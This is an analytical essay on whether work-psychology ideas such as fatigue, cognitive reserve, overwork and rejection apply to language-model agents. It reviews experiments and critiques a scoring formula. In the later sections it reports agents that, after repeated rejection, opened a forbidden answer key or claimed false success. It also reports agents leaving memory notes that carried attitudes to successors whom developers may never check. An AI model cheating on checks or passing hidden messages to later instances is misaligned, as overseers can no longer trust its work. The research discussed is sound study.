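One of the 13 constructs is much easier to justify because it uses research on human fatigue to assess a human. It tracks how long the human supervisor has been working and how many decisions they have made, and the agent applies stricter rules to itself when the supervisor is probably tired.

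### The arithmetic of cognitive reserve

The score meant for the scheduler is called cognitive reserve:

reserve = 1 − (0.5 × context + 0.3 × workload + 0.2 × memory load)

All three inputs range from 0 to 1, and context is the share of the context window in use. If the reserve is below 0.3, the agent should decline new work, ask for a fresh context or call in a person.

The sample message gives a context of 47 percent, a workload of 0.38 and a reserve of 0.41, but omits the memory load. Context and workload subtract 0.235 and 0.114 from 1, leaving 0.651. The maximum memory load of 1 would subtract another 0.2, so the reserve can't be lower than 0.451. A reserve of 0.41 would need a memory load of about 1.2.

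Most likely nobody calculated the sample, and the mistake is easy to fix. But only checking the arithmetic reveals it. Nobody has established what an agent with a reserve of 0.41 or 0.5 does, so watching the agent wouldn't show that the reported 0.41 should have been 0.5.

A more serious problem is that context counts more than once. Unratified lists the inputs to workload as the rate of tool calls, context pressure and the frequency of errors, and the inputs to memory load as the number of active tasks and the context load. Suppose that workload and memory load both happened to equal the context fraction c. Then

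reserve = 1 − (0.5c + 0.3c + 0.2c) = 1 − c

which is just the unused share of the window. The actual scores have other inputs, so reserve doesn't shrink to this entirely. But if context made up a third of workload and half of memory load, its total weight would be 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, not the 0.5 in the formula. Unratified gives no evidence for any of the weights.

Errors get in too, through workload, although the whole point was to stop relying on errors because they come too late.

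The scores can also contradict one another. A separate rule classifies the agent only by how full its context window is, and 15 to 59 percent counts as "optimal". An agent at 47 percent with the maximum workload and memory load is in the optimal zone, but its reserve is 0.265, so it should refuse work. An agent at 85 percent, with workload and memory load both at 0.5, is "overwhelmed" but has a reserve of 0.325, enough to accept the next task. Engagement also has different definitions in two posts. One bases it on the same context zones, while the other multiplies the rate of finished tasks by compliance with the rules. An agent that works fast and obeys every rule while its window is nearly full would score badly on the first definition and very well on the second.

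The name "cognitive reserve" is also a poor fit. It comes from research on aging and brain disease, where researchers use it to explain why people with similar brain damage can differ widely in how well they function. In people it is a lasting trait, whereas this score changes every ten tool calls. "Spare capacity" would be closer. De Waard and Lewis-Evans think of workload in people as the proportion of capacity in use. If the workload score were defined that way, a workload of 0.38 would leave 0.62 spare, and a second formula would be unnecessary.

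### Where 15, 60 and 80 percent come from

The zones are "understimulated" below 15 percent of the context window, "optimal" up to 60, "pressured" up to 80 and "overwhelmed" from 80 up. Unratified bases them on the inverted U and cites the 1908 experiment on mice, which can't supply percentages for a context window. It calls 60 percent a "design threshold", which means someone chose it, and describes it as the point where an agent's effort to follow its own rules starts to compete with the task. It gives no source for 15 or 80 percent.

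A later post on Unratified concedes that the inverted U "has not yet undergone empirical validation for language model systems", and that the first test, a comparison of different standing instructions, is still being designed. But the code already uses the curve as if it were settled, and the earlier post assures developers that the thresholds will carry over from one agent to another and that only some scaling constants need adjusting.

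The thresholds can at least be tested. Every agent starts its job understimulated, which a comment in the code links to a risk of "sycophantic autopilot", or mindless agreement with the user. Pasting in enough irrelevant text to fill 15 percent of the context window would move the agent into the optimal zone. If the curve is right, this should make the agent less sycophantic, which would be surprising.

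Percentages also depend on the size of the window. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. A history of 130,000 tokens takes up 65 percent of a 200,000-token window, so the agent counts as pressured. With a million-token window, the same text takes up 13 percent and the agent counts as understimulated, even if it is doing the same job. A rule in percentages assumes that trouble starts at a fixed share of the maximum. That may be true of some models, but a developer would have to show it.

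### What a long context does to a model

There is decent evidence that models can do worse with more text in the context window. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. They separately asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of input, one small model recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24 percent lower than without the essays.

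Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces, though not in every case. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell seven points on school mathematics and one point on multiple-choice questions, while a Gemini model's accuracy rose six points on the mathematics. All of these models are now old.

Liu (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each input contained one statement to look up, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". The rest was either neutral text, such as random words, or more statements in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. One model with 1.5 billion weights found the right code 96 to 100 percent of the time in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. With competing statements in the same positions, it found the code 11 to 21 percent of the time. In inputs of about 2,000 tokens, a single contradictory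 code cut the probability of the right answer to roughly a quarter of what it was with no other text.

Across five models, the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent of the variation in how much performance fell. A measure of how much attention the model still gave to the right statement explained 35 to 58 percent. Attention is the weight a model puts on each earlier piece of text as it computes the next. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so this doesn't prove that attention caused the fall.

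Liu thinks earlier tests overstated the effect of length because they used strange filler. Some evidence supports this. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of spaces cut one model's accuracy from 59 to 36 percent, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5 percent. But strange filler doesn't explain the results of Du and colleagues' main experiment, which used ordinary essays. The disagreement more likely comes from the tasks, since Liu's models had to look something up while Du's had to work something out. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. Almost all of the models were tiny by current standards.

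A scheduler can infer little from the share of the window in use without knowing what the window contains. An agent that has edited one file six times may have six versions of it in its window, five of them out of date, much like the river with several codes. The formula for cognitive reserve has no input for such contradictions.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Long jobs fail more often than short ones even if nothing about the agent changes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which half of the jobs fail:

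H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.99, H is 69 steps, so an agent that is exactly as reliable at step 69 as at step 1 will still fail half of its 69-step jobs. To find out whether the agent's condition changes, one has to look at the error rate per step. A manager who looks only at the failure rates of whole jobs might well conclude wrongly that the agent gets tired.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a very dull task. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of its runs, even the best model in the main test made a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a constant error rate adding up over time can't fully explain the decline.

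Next, the researchers rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. In larger models, the effect of length mostly disappeared, but the effect of errors did not. The researchers explain that a model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

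However, the models Sinha and colleagues tested that reason at length before answering did as well at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a perfect one. The leading models now reason this way, so a developer shouldn't assume that old errors still do the same damage. But they may still do so in most jobs, which are much more complex than the test's task of adding up numbers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which collects 2,518 agent runs, describes one early error compounding over many later steps that depend on it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes how a growing history makes it harder for the agent to keep track of what it has done and what remains.

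This shares some features with fatigue, in that performance declines over a job and the decline can reach work unrelated to the original mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that when sub-tasks share a history, an error in one can spread to otherwise unrelated decisions, and that some designs give each sub-task its own context to prevent this.

But in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the researchers wrote the mistakes into the models' histories, so a copy that had done no work got worse because of text about work. Nurses don't become exhausted from reading the notes of a colleague's bad shift. People also tend to get better at a simple task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, at least until they tire. And a system can keep working for a very long time when its designers split a job into small pieces, check for errors locally and choose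 among several answers by vote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system of this kind that completed a million-step task.

People will give an agent a break or lighter work if they believe it is fatigued, but they will delete text from its context window if they believe the text is misleading.

### Separating time, length and errors

In an ordinary log, elapsed time, context length and errors all increase together, so no amount of logged data will easily tell them apart. An extension of the experiment with 40 failed or successful calls can. The researcher again records whether each copy of the agent skips a required check on a short, unrelated task, but now varies three things independently:

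- Elapsed time. The tools either respond at once or take 12 minutes each, so that the same 40 calls take a few minutes or eight hours. Time stamps have to come out of the text, or the two windows won't be identical.
- Context length. The window holds either 20,000 or 120,000 tokens, and the difference is neutral text.
- Earlier errors. The 40 calls either fail or succeed, with results of equal length.

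This makes eight combinations. A researcher needs about 200 runs on each side of a comparison to have a good chance of detecting a rise in skipped checks from 10 to 20 percent. Since every run counts in all three comparisons, 400 runs are enough, or 50 per combination. The runs should come from many different jobs, because runs from the same job resemble one another.

The researcher then tries three remedies on further copies: leaving the agent idle overnight, deleting only the failed calls, and resetting the window completely. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other applies.

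| Explanation | Slow tools | More neutral text | Failed calls | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | No effect | More skipped checks | No effect | Deleting any text |
| Earlier errors | No effect | No effect | More skipped checks | Deleting the errors |
| Harder tasks later in the job | No effect | No effect | No effect | An easier task |
| Fatigue like a person's | More skipped checks | No effect | No effect, if the effort is equal | Rest |

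Given how language models work, slow tools shouldn't matter. If they do, the first causes to check are an expired login and a stray time stamp. The column is still worth including because only it would distinguish fatigue from the other explanations. Without it, the claim that agents don't tire rests only on their design. More than one explanation may hold, as length and errors both did for some of Sinha and colleagues' models.

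The formula for cognitive reserve also makes some odd predictions here. In a 200,000-token window, 100,000 tokens of neutral text lower the reserve by 0.25 through the first input alone. Forty failed calls can lower it only through workload, by at most 0.3 and probably by much less, since errors are one of three inputs to workload. Slow tools reduce the rate of tool calls, so they should lower the workload and raise the reserve, even though the text in the agent's context is the same.

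### Whether reserve adds anything to simpler measures

Even if reserve predicted failure, it might lack incremental validity, meaning that a scheduler could do as well with numbers it already has. The obvious alternatives are context length, the number of recent errors and the difficulty of the next task. People who build state scores are most likely to forget task difficulty.

The best-developed measure of difficulty is how long a task takes a person. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals to do software tasks, times them and averages the times of those who succeed. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and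 getting harder to measure, so a published horizon can soon be out of date.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A ten-hour horizon therefore wouldn't mean that a model works for ten hours. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. So a support agent that has closed 300 tickets has had a long session without doing a long task, and the analysis should treat session length and task length separately.

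Human time is a good but rough baseline. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, yet it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third, so most of the difference came from something other than length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. For 29 percent of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because valid measurements weren't available. A scheduler will seldom have even an expert's estimate for the next ticket, and will have to estimate the time from similar tickets.

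Their method for comparing predictions is easy to reuse. They fitted each statistical model on four fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every fifth. They judged the predictions with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, for which lower values are better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of failure and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

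For an agent's next task, the full model could be

log odds of failure = a + b₁ f(human time) + b₂ (context length) + b₃ (recent errors) + b₄ (reserve)

where f is a curve that can be flat in places. The developer fits it with and without the last term, and checks which version does better on new jobs.

A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. A scheduler hands out 400 tasks, and agents with a low reserve get most of the long ones because those agents are well into difficult projects and receive the next piece of the same project.

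| Invented data | Reserve below 0.3 | Reserve of 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 15 minutes | 4 of 40 failed (10%) | 16 of 160 failed (10%) |
| Tasks that take a person four hours | 80 of 160 failed (50%) | 20 of 40 failed (50%) |
| All tasks | 84 of 200 failed (42%) | 36 of 200 failed (18%) |

Reserve made no difference to the failure rate among tasks of the same length, although agents with a low reserve failed more than twice as often overall (bottom row). Always predicting the overall failure rate of 30 percent gives a Brier score of 0.210. Using reserve improves it to 0.196, using task length improves it to 0.170, and using both also gives 0.170. The scheduler should therefore use task length without reserve.

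Reserve is a fixed weighted sum of context, workload and memory load. If the baseline already includes those three as separate terms, adding reserve adds no information, because the statistical model can already form the same sum. The same problem applies to any score of this type. When data are scarce, reserve could still predict better than the separate terms, because fitted weights pick up noise. That would be a good reason to use the formula, but the advantage would come from the small sample and would not be evidence of a state called reserve. There would be a better argument for a construct if the same formula, unchanged, predicted failures in both tax work and chemistry, while the weights fitted to one were useless in the other.

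Using the score to assign work also removes the evidence needed to check it, because once the scheduler withholds work from every agent below 0.3, nobody can find out whether those agents would have failed. Ignoring the score for a random tenth of the tasks would solve this, but would cause a few failures if the score is accurate.

### What counts as doing the job well

So far, "failure" has been a yes-or-no judgment. That works for METR's tasks because a program can check the result. Success is harder to judge in most jobs, and I/O psychologists have argued for decades about what counts as good performance, a dispute they call the criterion problem.

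John Campbell influentially defined performance as what people do that serves the organization's goals, to the extent that they control it, and distinguished it from the results. A nurse can follow every procedure and the patient may still die. If an agent's task fails because a server was down, that is a bad result but arguably not bad performance, and a state score shouldn't be marked down for failing to predict it. However, this definition requires someone to judge behavior, which is slower and less reliable than counting results. Researchers also separate the core tasks of a job from things like helping colleagues, and both from harmful behavior, and people can do well on one of these and badly on another.

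The choice can reverse how a score is judged. In another invented example, one agent with a high reserve and one with a low reserve each receive 100 support tickets. Under company rules, ten of each agent's tickets must go to a human.

| Invented data, per 100 tickets | Reserve of 0.3 or more | Reserve below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the agent | 84 | 92 |
| Closed, and the customer didn't come back within a week | 80 | 74 |
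| Passed to a human as the rules required, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |

A developer who counts closed tickets will conclude that a low reserve is good for productivity. The other two rows suggest that agents with a low reserve close more tickets because they skip steps. The arithmetic is correct whichever row is used, and no statistical method can determine which one to use. The choice depends on what the company wants from the agents, and developers should make it before looking at the results.

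Agents look best on the outcomes that are easiest to collect. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A reserve score that predicts which code will pass its tests may not predict which evaluations will be worth running.

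The signs of agent decline in Unratified show how hard it is to choose an outcome. They include longer answers, more phrases such as "perhaps" and "it might", and more agreement with the user. Some of these could be symptoms of an agent in trouble, but an agent should also write "perhaps" when the evidence is thin, and it may agree with the user more often in the third hour because it better understands what the user wants. Someone who knows the work has to read a sample of the answers to tell the difference, preferably without having seen the scores.

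## Changing working conditions and observing the effects

An activity log can show that agents with many failed calls do worse on their next task, but it can't show that the failures caused the worse performance, because a hard job could cause both. If a researcher instead randomly chooses which agents will have failed calls, hard jobs will be about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain a difference in later performance.

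Researchers can even compare an agent with an identical copy that was not exposed to the failures, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* If the averages over many runs differ, the history of failures caused the difference, but researchers still have to find out what that history changed.

### Three explanations for the same effect

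Suppose a manager rejects an agent's work six times, and the agent then skips more checks than a copy whose work the manager accepted. The rejections may have produced a functional state that affects the agent roughly as discouragement affects a person. The persona explanation is that the agent behaves as a discouraged worker would in the text it learned from, without being in that worker's state. Or the rejections may have changed the task, because even an agent with no such state might conclude from six rejections of careful work that this manager doesn't want careful work.

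| Control condition | Functional state | Persona | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent an unrelated task for a different manager | Effect carries over | Effect carries over if the agent keeps the role | No effect |
| Ask a fresh copy to act like a worker after six rejections | Little or no effect | Same effect | Little or no effect |
| State what the rejections imply once, in neutral words | Little or no effect | Weaker effect | Same effect |

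A persona and a functional state are harder to separate than they appear in the table. If a role made an agent skip checks on every later task, the role would be an internal condition that causes the behavior. One practical difference is that a persona effect should end as soon as the agent is assigned another role. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports classic psychological experiments on agents in which one sentence about a persona could erase some effects, weaken others and reverse others. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A researcher should therefore repeat any experiment on working conditions with several roles and with no role.

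Even a state that survived these controls might be mislabeled. In one series of experiments, dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals with some control learn to suppress. Both accounts predict the same behavior in every shock experiment. Schulz and Scheuber describe how Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing a brain region in rats while the rats were ending their own shocks. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the default-passivity account predicts. Someone who claims that rejection discourages agents should likewise say what else it might be doing, and find a test for which the two explanations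 predict different results.

### The overwork experiment

The political economist Andrew Hall and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary work psychology, which they describe in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarize according to a rubric. In 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they varied four conditions independently:

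- Work. The manager either accepted the summary quickly, with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- Pay. The agent learned that all four workers earned the same, or that pay was unequal. The stated reason for inequality was performance, a coin flip or a preference for a system operated by a human.
- Manager's tone. The manager was either respectful or curt.
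- Threat of replacement. The agent either heard nothing about consequences or heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Each agent then rated political statements from 1 to 7. Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favorable to redistribution and labor unions, but the other two models didn't. Pay and treatment made no big difference in any of the three models.

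The average shift was only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, which is less dramatic than headlines such as ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) suggest. Five percent of a scale from 1 to 7 is 0.3 points, so an average of 4.0 might fall to 3.7. The largest standardized effect, in Sonnet, was d = −0.6, so the two averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart. A shift of 0.3 points is enough to produce that effect if the standard deviation is only 0.5. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a d of −0.2. Copies of one model tend to answer alike, so labels such as "medium to large", which come from research on people, make the change look more important than it is.

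"Overwork" is also a loose name for the repetitive condition, which had more rounds, more text in the context window and frequent, unfair rejections. Any of these could have shifted the models' answers, or just changed how they used the rating scale. A group given a clear reason for each of six rounds of revision would show whether repetition alone is enough to produce the effect.

### What research on fairness would predict

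According to equity theory, which John Stacey Adams developed in the 1960s, workers compare what they put into and get out of a job with what others do, and react when they come off worse. Later researchers expanded this idea of fairness to include fair procedures, honest explanations and respectful treatment. In 2001, Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies and found that these kinds of fairness were related to job satisfaction, commitment and other outcomes. Jerald Greenberg had already found effects on behavior in a 1990 study of factories that temporarily cut pay by 15 percent. Employees stole more during the cut, but the increase was much smaller where managers explained the cut fully and with regret.

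Unfair pay, a curt manager and unexplained rejections should all matter to people, but only the rejections clearly affected the agents. This is weak support for the idea that agents have anything like a human sense of fairness. It also fits poorly with a simple persona explanation, because the text models learn from contains many complaints about unfair pay and rude bosses.

The difference may be partly due to the amount of exposure. The rejections took up five or six rounds of conversation, while the agents heard about pay only after they had finished the task. A researcher could check this by announcing the unequal pay after every round. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the manager's tone, since at least the agents doing repetitive work heard from the manager repeatedly. The coin flip may also have been a poor test, because many people accept a coin flip as fair.

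### Notes to later agents and the persona explanation

Resetting an agent would normally erase any change in its opinions, so in a smaller follow-up, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves in a different setting. The notes seldom mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One Gemini agent advised its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Those that had read notes from the repetitive condition still expressed more radical views on average.

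Hall and his coauthors present this as evidence that the change can persist through memory notes, which developers may never read. That concern is reasonable, but the follow-up is also an accidental control, and its result favors the persona explanation. The new agents' answers shifted even though they had only read about a manager repeatedly rejecting work. Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar control, the "told copy", for changes that researchers train into a model's weights. A told copy receives a description of the history but doesn't go through it. If it changes in the same way, the experiment can't distinguish the effects of the history from those of the description.

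The experiment could also have used notes from strangers. If a human's note about a bad warehouse job changed the answers just as much, there would be little reason to say that one agent had passed its attitude on to another.

The researchers themselves suggest that agents given grinding work adopt the personas of people who do such work. They argue that the practical consequences are the same either way, because a persona can influence decisions about insurance claims or job applicants. It might, but they measured only survey answers, tweets and opinion pieces, not whether the agents then wrote worse summaries or followed fewer instructions. They plan to study whether agents might shirk or sabotage tasks. Some agents also wrote as if they knew they were in a study, which makes it harder to predict what they would do in an ordinary job.

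To test the persona explanation, a researcher could remove the workplace references from the prompt. An automatic checker would return "revision required" six times, with no mention of a manager, a team or Worker C. Most of the shift should disappear if the agents were imitating badly treated workers, but the shift should remain if repeated failure had put them in some state. Each agent should then summarize a new document, and people should grade the summaries without knowing which condition the agent was in.

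### Rejection, distress and rule-breaking

Repeated rejection has much larger effects on what some models write. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. With impossible number puzzles and eight turns, more than 70 percent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

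Claude Sonnet 4.5's political answers shifted the most in the overwork experiment, but here it produced little more than an occasional "ugh". Although the tasks were different, shifts in political answers and expressions of distress seem unlikely to be signs of the same reaction to rejection.

Soligo and colleagues trace the difference between models mainly to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models continued partly written replies with similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Further training on 280 pairs of replies then reduced Gemma's share of highly distressed responses from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. A developer who measures how one model reacts to rejection therefore can't assume that the next version will react the same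 way.

An agent can sound distressed and still do its job, so Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also measured behavior. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave. The model misbehaved 65 percent of the time after the rejections and 49 percent after the neutral replies. Both groups had the same number of turns, so a longer conversation alone can't explain the difference.

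This is some of the best evidence that a working condition changes what an agent does, but it is less clear that frustration is the cause. The agents could claim a false success, agree with a false statement, quit, or open a forbidden answer key. Almost all of the increase came from opening the key, which rose by 38 percentage points. After seven rejections, an agent has good reason to think that more reasoning won't help, and the key is the obvious thing left to try. One agent gave this reason, writing that it had "exhausted all logical approaches". The rejections may therefore have changed the agents' behavior by changing the task rather than by causing frustration.

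Other results also support this. Expressed frustration fell to almost nothing after a single neutral turn, and rejected agents were no worse at correcting arithmetic errors. However, the arithmetic task tested accuracy, so it could have missed a greater willingness to cheat. Readings of the model's internal signals did predict misbehavior, but small artificial changes to those signals didn't reproduce it.

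A researcher could add the missing condition by rejecting an agent's work on one puzzle and then offering it the answer key to a new, solvable one. If frustration leads agents to open keys, the agent should be more likely to open this one too, but not if opening the first key was a sensible response to that puzzle. The researcher could also tell another group once, in neutral terms, that nobody has solved the first puzzle by reasoning. If these agents opened its key as often as those whose work was rejected, frustration would not be needed to explain the behavior.

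Jhaveri and colleagues also found that extra training reduced misbehavior even when the trained and original models continued the same conversation. In one trained model, the rate fell by 16 percentage points. But that model also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so its behavior seems to have improved in general, rather than becoming less sensitive to rejection. Without the neutral conversations, the training would have appeared to reduce frustration.

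### Anxiety from a story

In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire on state anxiety. Given only the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored in the range that means little or no anxiety in people. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a military ambush, it scored in the high range, and a relaxation text then brought the score partway down. The questionnaire has equal numbers of items describing anxiety and calm, so a constant preference for high numbers can't explain the rise.

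Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the rise and fall in all four. They didn't find the fall that the original researchers had reported after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which was meant as a neutral control. The main effect therefore replicates well, but the replication doesn't establish what the effect means.

Schulz and Scheuber asked models from other developers to forecast how a person who read the same texts would score. The forecasts were right about the direction and approximate size of the rise and fall. GPT-4's answers are therefore what one would expect from a model that had learned how people respond to such stories and was continuing the text accordingly. The forecasts missed only one effect that held up in repeated runs, an unusually large fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's score after the relaxation texts.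 Schulz and Scheuber consider this a reason to examine that model's internals, not evidence that it had been anxious.

The forecast test puts anyone who thinks the state is real at a disadvantage. A model with a state exactly like human anxiety would also give predictable answers, so it would fail the test along with models that only imitate anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber accept this, and say that a correct forecast shows only that this questionnaire can't settle whether the state is present.

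In an older experiment, Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face by giving them a shock, letting them watch someone else get one, or telling them that one would come. All three groups had the same fear response when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer responded. An anxiety experiment on agents likewise needs an outcome that familiar stories about anxious people don't predict. It also needs a copy of the agent that is told to answer like somebody who has just read about an ambush, but isn't given the story. If that copy scores the same as one that read the story, playing a persona is enough to explain the result.

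Few researchers have run such controls. Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 studies of states in machines and used language models to code the studies. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, but no study of a model trained on text tested whether the model was just continuing that text. In 13 studies, the data supported some explanation other than a state shared with people.

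### The claimed inverted U

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, claims to have found this curve in agents, although its standing is doubtful even in people. Sixteen agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, were placed on a grid where they could gather food, move, fight or trade. Every agent lost some food each turn, called upkeep, and died if it had none left. Pasichnyk treated upkeep as pressure and the number of completed trades as cooperation. Trades peaked at an upkeep of 5.

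The games differed in length, though. At an upkeep of 7, the agents died so quickly that the game ended after 20 turns. The table adds three other ways to look at the same games.

| Upkeep | Completed trades | Turns | Trades per turn | Trades per 100 actions | Share of actions that were attempts to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.19 | 1.7 (game with 11 trades) | 2.8% and 4.4% |
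| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 6.9 | 8.4% |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 5.2 | 6.5% |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The inverted U disappears when trades are counted per turn. Trading jumps at an upkeep of 5, drops at 6 and rises again at 7, where it is twice as frequent as at 2. Counting trades per action is arguably fairer, because dead agents take no actions and can't trade, and this brings back the inverted U with a gentler fall. But attempts to trade were most common at the highest pressure. About 19 of the 201 actions in that game were attempts to trade, and only eight succeeded, compared with 29 of about 35 attempts at an upkeep of 5. If too much stress had made cooperation collapse, the agents under the greatest pressure should not have been trying to cooperate the most.

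Pasichnyk warns that percentages can mislead when agents die early, and so can totals when a game is cut to a third of its length. A bigger problem is that every level except 2 had only one game. In an earlier version with the same number of food and token sites, three games at an upkeep of 2 had 0, 4 and 37 trades. The versions differ, so these results don't belong on the same curve, but 37 is higher than the supposed peak. The 29 trades could come from one unusual game.

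If the peak is real, the changed task explains it well enough. Agents gain more from trading when food is short, but their partners die when it is very short. Pasichnyk had no separate measure of arousal, and the results can be explained without it. A good control would replace the language model with a few fixed rules, such as "gather if there is food here, otherwise offer tokens for food". If agents that follow these rules produce the same curve, the curve comes from the game. Another group could play with an upkeep of 2 after reading that it will soon rise to 7, which would change the threat but not yet the supply of food.

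### Pay, threats and tone

A social media post popularized the idea of offering models money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early test of promised tips, from $1 to $1,000, on models that are all now outdated. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts offered $0.50 per correct answer, while others stated that there was no pay.

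Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with the offer of pay and 68.1 percent without it. Each average covers 3,680 attempts, so an improvement of more than about three points is unlikely. The researchers also told some models that they were human participants. Their accuracy was 68.6 percent with or without the offer. Even then, the models apparently didn't imitate a person who works harder for money.

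Belotti and colleagues' conclusion that models always work at maximum effort is too strong, because many models can vary how long they reason before answering. The experiment set this effort to "high" wherever the model allowed it and limited the length of the output. An agent that decides how long to reason and whether to check its answer has more room to vary its effort. The money offered was also useless to the models. If an agent instead earned credits for extra tool calls, it might take more care on the paid task simply because it was planning well. The researcher would therefore also need an unpaid, unrelated task to find out whether the agent had become more motivated in general.

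The researchers also suggest that steady accuracy over many attempts could reveal that a participant is a machine, since people improve with practice or get tired. In their own experiment, every attempt was an independent request, so earlier attempts could not affect later ones. An agent that did all the tasks in one context window might well get worse.

The evidence on threats is thinner. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threats were associated with changes in the performance of three models, but acknowledges that the design can't establish why. A threat also implies that the answer is important. Comparing threats with prompts that convey the same importance calmly, such as by explaining that a surgeon will rely on the answer, would show whether the threat itself has an effect of its own.

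*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped a model answer a question and sometimes made it do worse, and that the direction was hard to predict. If rudeness put models in a bad state, one would expect a more consistent effect. Sensitivity to wording seems a more likely explanation, and researchers can test it by comparing polite and rude prompts with several neutral rewordings. If performance varies as much among the neutral versions as between the polite and rude ones, tone has no special effect.

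### Deadlines

Time limits change what agents achieve, often because the agents can't track how much time has passed. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of agents that had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. All the agents knew the total time, but only some saw how much was left at each turn. With one version of GPT-5.1, showing the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4 to 32 percent. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal in at least 98 percent of negotiations.

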